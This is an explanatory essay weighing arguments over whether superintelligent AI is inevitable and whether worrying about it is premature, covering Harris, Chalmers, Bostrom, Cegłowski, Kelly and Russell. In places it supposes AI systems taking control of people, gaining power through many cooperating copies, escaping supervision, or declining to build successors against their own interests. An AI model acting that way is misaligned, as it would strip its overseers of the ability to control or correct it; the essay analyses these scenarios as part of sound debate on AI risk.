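# Is superintelligent AI inevitable, and is it too early to worry? The arguments and the replies

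## The two claims and the terms they use

A superintelligence is an AI system that would far exceed the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built one. Much of the public argument about superintelligence concerns two claims: that continued progress makes it unavoidable, and that it is too early to worry about it.

The conclusion of the inevitability argument is that people will build superintelligence unless civilisation collapses or they deliberately stop. A prematurity argument is any argument that the danger, even if real, does not yet call for worry or work.

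In his 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris argues that people will build superintelligent machines sooner or later and that nobody knows how long it would take to learn to do it safely. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell rejects his colleagues' reasons for not worrying, one by one, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an October 2019 article drawn from his book *Human Compatible*. Both men are worried. Russell also chooses which sceptics to quote and admits that some of their arguments "hardly merit refutation", so his article is a better guide to the replies than to the best case for not worrying.

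### The terms

Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that can do nearly every cognitive task about as well as a capable person. A system that could keep a firm's accounts, plan school lessons, talk someone through a plumbing repair and learn a new trade on request would qualify. A pocket calculator does not qualify, although it is better than any person at long division, and neither does AlphaGo, the program that became world champion at the board game Go.

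Superintelligence far exceeds the human level across the same broad range of abilities. A single system would, for example, prove theorems the best mathematicians can't, plan better than the best generals, and sell more than the best salespeople. Evidence that human-level machines are coming is not enough to show that far more capable ones will follow.

Recursive self-improvement usually fills the gap. In this process, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. For example, a system might find a cheaper way to train its successor, and the successor, being a better researcher, might find two more. A program can also learn without improving itself recursively. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described checkers programs that adjusted their play from the record of past games and could beat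 their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Those programs got better at checkers but not at writing checkers programs. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine ability driven by recursive self-improvement. That the rise would be rapid is an extra claim, because recursive self-improvement could also happen slowly.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users want it to pursue. A simple example of failure also comes from Wiener. An owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and the unsaleable stock bankrupts him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory worked as programmed, but the instructions left out something the owner cared about. Misalignment can do limited harm, as it does here, but Russell argues that the same mistake becomes catastrophic when the system has superhuman abilities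 and operates across the whole world.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity could never recover. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be horrifying but not existential. Some bad outcomes of superintelligence would not be existential either. Harris expects that even a machine that behaves exactly as its makers intend would cause unemployment and inequality on a scale nobody has seen. So when someone says it is too early to worry about "the danger", they could mean either kind.

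### Where the worry comes from

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) warned that machines might one day take control of mankind, before the electronic computer existed. The version that computer scientists still quote comes from Turing (1951), in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May of that year. Turing reasoned that a digital computer with enough storage and the right programme can imitate any other calculating machine, so if brains are such machines, a computer can imitate a brain. He conceded that nobody knew how to write the programme. Such a machine "might think more intelligently than we do, and then where should we be?" Even if people kept it subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought they should feel greatly humbled as a species. Russell quotes this passage but cuts the lines that bear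 most directly on the two claims. In those lines, Turing says that the danger, "if it comes at all", will almost certainly come within the next millennium, and calls it "remote but not astronomically remote". He thought the danger was a fit cause for anxiety, even though he did not claim it was inevitable and allowed up to a thousand years for it to arrive. In another talk that year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) went further, though only after asking his listeners to assume for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. He thought it would not take the machines long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

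Wiener added that a machine could be dangerous just by being faster than people, even if it was no cleverer. If people cannot step in before the machine has finished, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His gravest case was a machine that learns strategy from war games. If the scoring rules do not match what a country really wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. He also expected the brain to stay ahead at some level "for a long time at least", so his warning does not depend on superintelligence. The statistician I. J. Good brought superintelligence into the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines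 is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. "Unquestionably" is a strong word for so short an argument, since the better designs might be only slightly better and each further step might be harder than the last. Good added that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Despite this proviso, his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

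### Four positions

Settling one of the two claims doesn't settle the other, though people often argue as if it did. The easiest way to see this is to look at who holds which claim.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long forecast human-level AI by 2029 and expects machines to go far beyond it as computing power grows. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, also thinks that superintelligence may be close, but he campaigns for an international ban, which assumes that development can be stopped. Harris gives no date. He grants for argument's sake that the machines may be 50 or 100 years away and holds that the delay would not change his conclusion, so he represents the "distant" view more because his argument allows for a long wait than because he predicts one.

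Clear examples of people who think superintelligence is impossible are harder to find. Russell cites a report from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, in which a panel of researchers wrote that no race of superhuman robots was "on the horizon or probably even possible". He takes this as a denial that human-level AI is possible, though the remark is strictly about robots like those in films. He also cites Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who considers "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. That would make superintelligence ill-defined, which is not quite the same as impossible. Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith hold the view more clearly, arguing in a book that no computer could ever match human intelligence.

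| Position on superintelligence | What follows for action | A holder |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable and near | Stopping is not an option, so the work is to make the machines safe, and quickly | Kurzweil |
| Inevitable and distant | The work can wait only if it takes less time than remains | Harris |
| Avoidable and near | Whether to build at all is a live decision, and an urgent one | Yudkowsky |
| Impossible | There is nothing to prepare for, though weaker systems may still do harm | Landgrebe and Smith |

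The right-hand column lists people who hold each position, though they may not accept everything in the middle column. Kurzweil, for instance, is much more optimistic than his row suggests. One could also think superintelligence is both avoidable and distant, in which case there is time to decide whether anyone should build it.

Harris and Yudkowsky disagree about whether superintelligent AI is inevitable, but they agree that worry is warranted. The AI researcher Andrew Ng thinks such machines are too far off to worry about. He and Harris could agree on when they will arrive and still disagree about whether to worry now, because they differ on lead time, which is how long it takes to prepare for a danger, counted from the start of serious work. If a machine is fifty years away, preparation can wait if it takes five years but is already late if it takes sixty. Landgrebe and Smith consider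 worry about superintelligence mistaken rather than early, so no later date would make it timely.

People also call worry premature for reasons other than how far off superintelligence is. Roman Yampolskiy's survey of objections, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), lists "Too Far" first, but also includes the objections that progress will be gradual enough to leave time, that no obvious path leads from present systems to general ones, and that harms already under way should come first. That last objection would be just as strong if superintelligence were known to be ten years away. The survey is more useful for its coverage than as a verdict on the objections. The longer survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), also titled *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorts the objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which more or less assumes they are wrong before discussing them.

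### How to judge the arguments

Most of these arguments are short, and most leave something out. It helps to state an argument's conclusion exactly, list its premises, find the premise it depends on most, ask what evidence would change our view of that premise, and then ask what the argument implies we should do.

Russell reports hearing other researchers argue that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and did not take over the world, so superhuman AI is no cause for worry. Both stated premises are true. But the conclusion is about machines that are superhuman at nearly everything, so the argument also depends on the unstated premise that what holds for a machine with one superhuman skill also holds for a machine with all of them. That premise would be more plausible if systems kept getting broader and still did only what their users asked, as a calculator does, and less plausible if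 broader systems began to take steps nobody had asked for. Refuting the argument removes one reason not to worry, but does not itself give anyone a reason to worry.

The same treatment is due to the worried side, and Harris makes it easier by naming the three assumptions on which his conclusion rests.

A common mistake is to treat the claim that superintelligent machines will come eventually as a claim that they will come soon. *Technological Singularity*, an essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, quotes Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. Good's argument about machines designing machines doesn't supply a date, and the century ended without such a machine. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic*, commentators in this century have kept up the habit, with ultraintelligent computers always just around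 the corner. The reverse mistake is to conclude from a missed date that the machines will never come, when the missed date refutes only the forecast. Harris says that the rate of progress doesn't matter because any progress gets there in the end, so his argument cannot tell anyone whether to expect the machines in ten years or in five hundred.

Sliding from "possible" to "likely" is harder to notice, because a small chance of a very large loss can justify preparation. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy fairly object that people who call superintelligence remote ignore the "non-zero possibility" that it arrives early. But later in the same paragraph they call the matter "a very near-term issue" without estimating how likely an early arrival is, and they attribute the lack of urgency to a lack of education. An argument from small chances and high stakes may well be a good one, but it needs a rough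 estimate of how small the chances are.

Harris compares people's relation to superintelligent machines with ants' relation to people. Builders bear ants no malice but destroy them when a building has to go up. The analogy shows that power and indifference are enough to cause harm, even without hatred, but not that the machines will be indifferent. Ants had no hand in making people, whereas engineers choose what to train a machine to do and can test it before they release it. Those differences may not help much, but finding out takes evidence about machines. Ng's comparison of the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars also assumes what he needs to show, that the danger is remote.

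## The argument that superhuman machines are bound to come

### Harris's three assumptions

Harris asks his audience to imagine two doors. Behind one, people stop making progress in building intelligent machines, and he thinks only something that wrecks civilisation, such as a nuclear war or an asteroid, could bring that about for good. Behind the other, they improve the machines year after year until the machines are smarter than they are. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming, he says, must find something wrong with one of three assumptions:

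1. Intelligence is information processing in physical systems.
2. People will continue to improve their intelligent machines.
3. Humans do not stand at the peak of intelligence, or anywhere near it.

He gives a short reason for each assumption. Brains are made of atoms and have general intelligence, so matter can have it. People want cures for Alzheimer's and cancer and a better grasp of economics and climate, so they will go on building whatever helps. And it would be odd if the range of intelligence, which runs from chickens through ordinary people to the mathematician John von Neumann, stopped just past von Neumann. Showing that minds far above ours are possible takes more argument than that. In *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, Davey (2016) writes that readers need only accept the three assumptions to recognise "the inevitability of superintelligent AI".

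Harris's argument isn't valid, because its premises could all be true in a world that never gets superintelligence. Suppose brains are physical information processors and much greater minds are possible. Engineers might still improve their chess programs, translators and medical scanners every year forever without building a system that can do everything a person can. Or they might build broader systems, but with each year's improvement smaller than the last. In both cases people keep making progress, as Harris says they will, but may never reach superintelligence. The premise that intelligence is physical doesn't help much either, since the Sun is also physical and nobody can build one.

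The two doors also leave out some possibilities. Machines might improve for a while and then level off, or people might decide to stop while civilisation is in good health. Harris dismisses the decision to stop by saying there is "no brake to pull", but that is a political claim that doesn't follow from the nature of intelligence.

### Chalmers's three steps

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a stricter version. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His AI is roughly human-level AI, and his AI++ is superintelligence. The argument then runs:

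1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Absent defeaters, if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

This argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Chalmers wrote it out this way partly to make critics say which one. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. He chose these loose limits to make the premises easier to accept. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not to arrive before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

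A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a disaster or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, such as people losing interest or someone actively preventing the work. AI+ systems might also decline to build successors, perhaps because they see that successors would not be in their interests. Chalmers does not count everything that could keep superintelligence from arriving as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion almost trivially true. For example, if superintelligence is too hard for anyone to design, a premise of the argument is false, but there is no defeater.

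Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely obstacle. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) accepts that AI++ is likely but denies that it is quite inevitable, because its likelihood depends on how likely defeaters are. In a hypothetical case where each of the three steps has an independent 90% chance of escaping defeaters, the chance that all three escape is about 73%, even if every premise is true.

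For the first step, Chalmers relies mainly on brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense of a complex system of parts that obey laws, and that people will be able to emulate it before long. An emulation would be an AI, so he concludes that there will be AI before long unless something prevents it.

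A few philosophers and physicists deny that the brain is a machine. One can also object that an emulation would have no understanding or consciousness, but Chalmers avoids this by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. The claim that people will have the capacity to emulate a brain is harder to establish. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, he estimates that people will be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allows a second century for whatever else matters inside the brain and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admits that these rough estimates "are not science". They are reasonable guesses, but they mean that the emulation argument is a reason to expect human-level AI eventually and gives little indication of when.

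Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. This argument is weaker than it looks, because intelligence may almost never evolve. We would still find ourselves on a planet where it did, since the other planets would have nobody to notice its absence. Chalmers partly accepts this objection, so he gives the evolutionary argument only a secondary role.

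The second step, from AI to AI+, relies on "extendible methods", ways of building a system that engineers can easily improve to get a more intelligent one. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible. Chalmers's example is that better sex does not give people cleverer babies. Brain emulation, his main support for the first step, gives no direct support to the second, because past a certain point improving the emulation only makes it a more accurate copy of an ordinary brain. Chalmers replies that fast emulations, or large groups of them, would help researchers find an extendible method. He adds that machine learning is probably extendible already, because people can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. This reply seems right, but it only supports getting a little beyond the human level. That is enough for the second step, and the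 argument for going further depends on the third.

### From possible to built

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives a shorter argument based on what he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If superintelligence is such a capability and the effort continues, then people will obtain superintelligence.

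The argument depends almost entirely on the conjecture, and Bostrom gives two ways it could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research in general continues. He doubts the second because progress in other fields makes a neglected technology easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough. A government that refuses to fund a line of research may therefore only delay it. But "in the long run" could mean any length of time, and Bostrom accepts that a reader may find the idea plausible without thinking it strictly true. He also points out that people may have a capability and not use it.

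| Version | Valid as stated? | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Harris | No | That the improvements are broad enough and add up to enough |
| Chalmers | Yes | That better designers keep making better designers, and that no defeater intervenes |
| Bostrom | Yes, given that superintelligence is possible and research continues | That continued research eventually obtains everything important that is possible |

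### Whether any rate of progress is enough

Harris claims that the rate of progress doesn't matter. Suppose a machine's general ability stands at 50 on a scale where the human level is 100. It reaches the human level in 5 years if engineers add 10 points a year, and in 50 years if they add 1. Harris is right in both cases because the gains are steady.

If the gains instead halve each year (10, then 5, then 2.5, and so on), their sum never exceeds 20, so the machine never passes 70, even if engineers improve it every year forever. If the gains shrink more slowly, as 10, 10/2, 10/3 and so on, their sum grows without limit and the machine reaches 100 after 83 years. With gains shrinking in the same way, it would take about 1.8 million more years to reach 200.

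So Harris needs a further premise, that gains do not shrink too fast. How fast they can shrink depends on how far the machine has to go. Suppose a machine starts at 50, human level is 100, the first year's gain is 10, and each later gain is a fixed fraction of the one before. The machine passes 100 only if that fraction is above four fifths. At nine tenths, it passes 100 in the seventh year and then levels off below 150, so people would get human-level AI quite soon but might never get superintelligence.

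One possible objection is that ability has no natural scale. Chalmers concedes that his own argument can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a rescaled one. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so a machine that scores below the human level will still be below it. Rescaling can change whether a machine that scores 150 counts as far above the human level.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott (2012), in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, raised the shrinking-gains objection to the step from AI+ to AI++, pointing out that a series of exponentially smaller increases approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definition rules this out, because each machine in his series exceeds its maker by at least a fixed amount, δ. That keeps the argument valid, but it doesn't show that anyone can build the next machine. For that he relies on a "proportionality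 thesis", which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers describes how this thesis could fail. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, so that the machines never get more than about 21% above their starting point.

Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what people design. Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person of his time designed nothing important. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this kind of evidence is local. It supports proportionality at some points, but the singularity hypothesis requires it at every point. The summary adds that Chalmers conflates design ability with intelligence.

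Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, so requiring it to hold at every point is too strict. If each generation is 10% better than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. Still, one comparison between Turing and his contemporaries is weak evidence that the thesis would hold for 49 generations beyond anything yet observed. A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks showed how easily this reasoning can go beyond the evidence. A superteacher would be someone who surpasses all existing teachers. Since teachers also teach teachers, a superteacher could train even better ones, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, probably because pupils' brains limit what even brilliant teaching can achieve. Machine designers may face no such limit, or may reach theirs much later, but this has to be shown.

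Economists who study research know two reasons why added effort yields shrinking gains. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls them "fishing out" and "stepping on toes". Fishing out means that the easier discoveries are made first, so the same rate of progress takes more and more effort. Stepping on toes means that researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way. In the paper's model, making a century's worth of technological progress in a decade would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade. The paper expects AI to increase effort by far more than that, about ten million times in a scenario it calls conservative, and so to more than offset the shrinking gains.

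Whether machines could keep AI research accelerating on their own depends on r, the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times output doubles when cumulative effort doubles. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that if r is below one after machines have taken over the research, progress fades over time. It concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but warns that this finding comes from limited data and simplified models. Harris's argument does not require an explosion, since people might still reach human-level AI by adding researchers and computers even if r were below one. It does require the gains to add up, which is an empirical claim.

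### What a million-fold speed-up would achieve

Harris also argues that speed alone could take AI from human level to far beyond us. He imagines a machine no cleverer than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, he says, so in a week the machine would do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work. The arithmetic is about right, since a million weeks is a little over 19,000 years.

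But it assumes that a machine with circuits a million times faster thinks a million times faster. *It's not Intelligence*, on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, replies that anyone who has used a word processor for twenty years should doubt this, since computers have become enormously faster and people still wait for them. Reproducing a single human thought might take a great many electronic steps. The speed of the circuits therefore doesn't settle how fast the machine would think, though the speed-up could still be large.

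Even if the machine thinks a million times faster, research would still involve waiting. Cells have to grow, patients have to respond to a drug, and a factory has to make the new chip before anyone can test it. Suppose such waiting takes up 5% of research time now and faster thinking can't shorten it. A project that used to take 100 weeks would still take at least 5, even if the other 95 shrank to almost nothing. The machine would therefore do less than 20 weeks' worth of research in a week, while Harris promised 20,000 years' worth. Even half of his million-fold speed-up would require waiting to make up only about a millionth of the total, or roughly thirty seconds in a year of research.

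A similar limit applies if machines cannot do some research tasks at all. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves that research capacity then has a ceiling of L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), however much automated labour there is. L is human research labour, α is the share of tasks that machines can do, and σ measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. If machines do 95% of the tasks and σ is zero, which means every task is indispensable, the ceiling is 20 times what the humans could do alone. If σ is one half, it is 400 times. The best reply on Harris's side also follows from this model, because more capable machines can take over more of the tasks and so raise the ceiling. They might also replace some experiments with simulations and cut the waiting from 5% to 1%, which would raise that limit from 20 times to 100.

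Chalmers also appeals to speed, as a fallback in case intelligence runs into a limit. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years, and thinks it would stand many levels above us. It would, but the project spent most of its money on plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford to make uranium and plutonium, and a being that finished the calculations in a second would still have had to wait for the plants. Such delays mean that superintelligence need not follow within days of machines reaching the human level, but they don't make it less likely to arrive in the end. Research that goes 20 times faster would still be astonishing, and the machines doing it would be hard to supervise.

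### Cegłowski's premises and objections

In his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), on his site Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski tries to refute the argument of Bostrom's 2014 book of the same name. He finds six premises in it: thinking minds exist; the brain is an ordinary though very complicated arrangement of matter; many kinds of mind are possible, including much smarter ones; computers can still get a great deal smaller and faster; an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics; and it would want to improve itself, whatever its goals.

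Cegłowski mostly accepts the premises about matter and possible minds. But his list leaves out a premise that Harris states openly, that people will keep working until they reach the human level. He also overstates the premise about self-improvement. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, points out that Bostrom claims only that self-improvement would serve many different goals if it is feasible, not that every intelligent system will want it. This weaker claim is easier to defend and allows for exceptions.

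Six of Cegłowski's objections are about whether superhuman machines would come, and how fast. Several others are about whether a clever machine could get its way with people, or what kind of person believes in superintelligence.

One objection, from Maciej Cegłowski, is that nobody can define intelligence, so nobody knows whether it can keep increasing. For all we know, he says, anything much smarter than a human would be "crippled by existential despair". MIRI answers that the argument doesn't depend on a definition. The abilities that let people, but not mice, build submarines and particle accelerators evolved to solve quite different problems, so some abilities are very general. Chalmers has a better answer. He replaces intelligence with any ability that helps a system make systems with more of that ability, such as programming, and asks which other abilities would increase with it. Programming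 ability can be tested, so the objection about definitions no longer applies. But he admits that it is an open question how much other abilities would increase, and a machine that was superhuman only at programming would not be a superintelligence.

Cegłowski also points out that AI was succeeding in 2016 by training fairly simple networks on huge amounts of data. A trained network is opaque, and he saw no way to keep improving one except by retraining it on more data. MIRI partly concedes this and says that the danger deserves work even if such machines are far off, which may be true but doesn't defend the premise. A more direct reply is that retraining is enough, because recursive self-improvement can work by having each system develop its successor, without anyone editing a finished network. Whether the gains are large enough has to be measured. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence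 explosion?* reports that productivity gains had not yet reached the level an explosion needs, though those from newer systems were likely approaching it.

The same reply answers much of his argument from brain surgery. He says he cannot become the greatest neurosurgeon who ever lived by repeatedly operating on the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, because brains are too interconnected, and artificial minds may be too. MIRI says this is one of the obvious ways people and machines might differ. A system that finds a quicker way to do its arithmetic can install the change, restart, and be faster at everything. That is a fair point, but greater speed would not let a system do everything. MIRI itself notes that all the computing power in the universe would not crack a strong encryption key by brute force.

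His argument from childhood is that children need years of contact with the world and other people before they can think well, and cleverer animals take longer to grow up, so the first AI might need decades of babysitting. MIRI replies that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years handles 100,000 visits, about as many as Britain's National Health Service handles in 3.6 hours. A system trained on one year of the service's records would therefore have about 50,000 years of medical experience. This reply works for anything a machine can learn from many cases at once, but not for what can only be learned by waiting. If a treatment has side effects that appear after ten years, treating a million patients today won't reveal them any sooner.

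Cegłowski also objects that a brilliant machine might be idle, like his roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who spent his days lying around and playing *World of Warcraft*. This is possible, but MIRI points out that companies have strong reasons to sell machines that do useful work and little reason to sell ones that play games all day. A firm that built an idle machine would presumably change the training and try again. Idleness would keep superintelligence from arriving only if every such system were idle and nobody could fix the problem.

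The last of the six is named after *Gilligan's Island*, the television comedy about castaways who cannot build a boat even though one of them is a brilliant professor. Cegłowski says that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on an island, would take centuries to make a microchip, because intelligence belongs to whole civilisations more than to single minds. MIRI disagrees, because a data centre could run many copies of the same genius, which would all start with humanity's accumulated knowledge and pass on what they learn to each other. That is a good answer to the claim that a single mind can't do much, but a weaker one to the problem of tools. *It's not Intelligence* makes a similar point about Hero of Alexandria, who could design a steam engine but lacked the metallurgy to make strong boilers. A thousand copies of a chip designer would still need a chip factory, and would have to wait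 for one to be built or persuade the owners of an existing one to let them use it.

Most of these objections concern how fast the machines would improve themselves. If Cegłowski is right about childhood and brain surgery, there may be no intelligence explosion, but human engineers could still reach superintelligence slowly, and Harris's argument doesn't require anything faster. MIRI's position does depend partly on speed. MIRI listed the beliefs that would bring it closer to Cegłowski's side if it gave them up, and one was that self-improvement can produce a feedback loop with "doubling times closer to weeks than to years".

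## Whether intelligence above the human level is possible

Harris's third assumption is that humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. If he is wrong, machines could not become much smarter than humans, however fast they improve. Some critics make the more basic objection that "smarter than humans" doesn't mean anything, or that nobody could build such a machine. Either objection, if correct, would defeat the argument that superintelligent AI is inevitable.

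### Kelly's five assumptions

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) lists five assumptions he sees behind the belief that superhuman AI will arise soon. He says that no evidence supports any of them and offers five "heresies" in their place.

| Assumption | Kelly's heresy | Does superintelligence need the assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than us, exponentially | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless | No, the assumption is about pace, but the heresy would rule out superintelligence by itself |
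| We will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like our own | Humans don't have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either | Only in part: it needs broad ability, but not a mind like ours |
| We can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit the emulation of human thinking | No, unless copying the brain is the only route |
| Intelligence can expand without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite | No, a limit far above the human level is enough |
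| Superintelligence can solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress | No, this is about what it would achieve |

Superintelligence could therefore be possible even if most of the assumptions are false. The assumption about silicon is an example. Kelly argues that very different hardware can't run the same thought process at the same speed, so very human-like thinking needs something very like human tissue, and by then it would be cheaper to make a human. If he is right, Chalmers's route through brain emulation may not work. But Kelly also expects silicon to give rise to "big, complex, unhuman-like minds", and such minds could still outperform ours.

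Of Kelly's heresies, only the claim that intelligence has many dimensions would end the discussion if it were true. Kelly says people picture intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with small animals at the bottom, geniuses at the top, and machines about to go higher. But nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Machines will also be better than us on some dimensions and worse on others, so Kelly would call them different from us rather than smarter.

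Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions, but his conclusion doesn't follow. A pupil who gets higher marks than another in every subject is the better pupil, however many subjects the school teaches. If each leads in some subjects, there may be no fact about who is better overall until somebody decides how much each subject counts. So having many dimensions makes some comparisons undecidable, but it doesn't make all of them meaningless. Anyone could check task by task whether a machine is a superintelligence, without placing all minds on a single scale. Kelly relies on such a comparison when he predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better", since his prediction could only be true or false if the comparison is meaningful.

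Kelly's prediction is a better argument than the claim about meaning. He supports it with an engineer's maxim that nobody can optimise every dimension at once. A Swiss Army knife, for example, does many jobs but none of them very well. He says that after 200 years of industry, machines as a class beat people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

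Trade-offs are severe when parts compete for the same space, but a data centre has plenty of room. A system there could keep a calculator, a chess program and a translator and use whichever the job needs, so getting better at chess wouldn't make it worse at arithmetic. Trade-offs also apply to people. Kelly says that human minds are a very specific type, which evolved to keep our species alive. If so, they are unlikely to be the best possible minds for proving theorems or designing drugs, and a generalist machine could be better than us at both, even if specialist machines were better still.

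### The chimpanzee reply

Russell answers that a machine could exceed people on every relevant dimension, and would then be smarter even by Kelly's standards, but he doesn't think he needs so strong an assumption. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even on tasks designed for humans, such as recalling a sequence of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. Russell says this is "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, who survive only because people allow it.

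The reply succeeds because one kind of being can dominate another without surpassing it on every dimension. This doesn't depend on whether Russell is right about chimpanzee memory, since Kelly's squirrels support the same point. Someone can therefore accept everything Kelly says about dimensions and still worry about machines that could dominate us.

The reply doesn't show how large a lead is possible. Humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees, but it might not be possible to be much more intelligent than humans. Humans also owe much of their power over chimpanzees to their numbers, and to the language and tools that earlier generations left them. A naked person alone in a forest has no great advantage over a chimpanzee. Machines could gain power over people in a similar way if many copies shared what they learned, even if no copy was much more intelligent than a person. The danger therefore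 may not require a vast gap in intelligence. But because human dominance over chimpanzees depends so much on these other advantages, it is weak evidence that such a gap is possible.

How much better than people a machine could be probably depends on the task. A careful child can always force a draw at noughts and crosses, so no mind could reliably beat her. At arithmetic, an ordinary laptop is already many millions of times faster than any person. Weather forecasting is somewhere in between, because small measurement errors grow until no one could predict, even with perfect reasoning, whether it will rain in three months. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect that machines will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections. A superintelligence could matter enormously if most of the tasks that give people power are like arithmetic, but it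 would matter less than its name suggests if most are like noughts and crosses.

Kelly also argues that intelligence must be finite because every physical quantity known to science is finite. Russell puts a version of this among the arguments that hardly deserve an answer. A finite limit on intelligence could still be far above the human level, just as the speed of light is finite but about 30 million times the speed of a sprinter.

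Kelly's follow-up question, "Why can't we be at the maximum?", is harder to answer. We could be, but that would be a strange coincidence. The human brain had to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts. Evolution also selected for leaving descendants, and for most of human history being good at algebra did little to help with that. Engineers building AI don't face these constraints. This is a good reason to expect that AI could exceed the best humans, but a weaker reason to expect that it could exceed them by the enormous margin superintelligence requires.

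Even if intelligence above the human level is possible, it may be expensive to reach. When Kelly asked Ray Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil answered that each added level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms. Kelly took this to mean that the effort is growing exponentially while ability rises one level at a time. If each level cost ten times as much as the last, the sixth level above today's would cost a million times as much as today's. People could run out of money long before they reached any limit on intelligence itself.

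### Whether anyone could build it

Stanford's AI100 panel wrote in 2016 that a race of superhuman robots was probably not "even possible". Russell compares this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He points out that the panel offered no arguments or evidence, and suspects that its members were uniting to defend their field against what they saw as attacks. The complaint about missing arguments is fair, but the guess about motives doesn't show that the panel was wrong, since people can believe something true out of group loyalty.

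Russell also asks what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He seems to think there could be none, but science can sometimes rule out a whole class of machines without testing each one, as the second law of thermodynamics does for perpetual motion machines. A comparable law about intelligence would be a very good reason to stop worrying, but nobody has found one, and the panel didn't claim to have.

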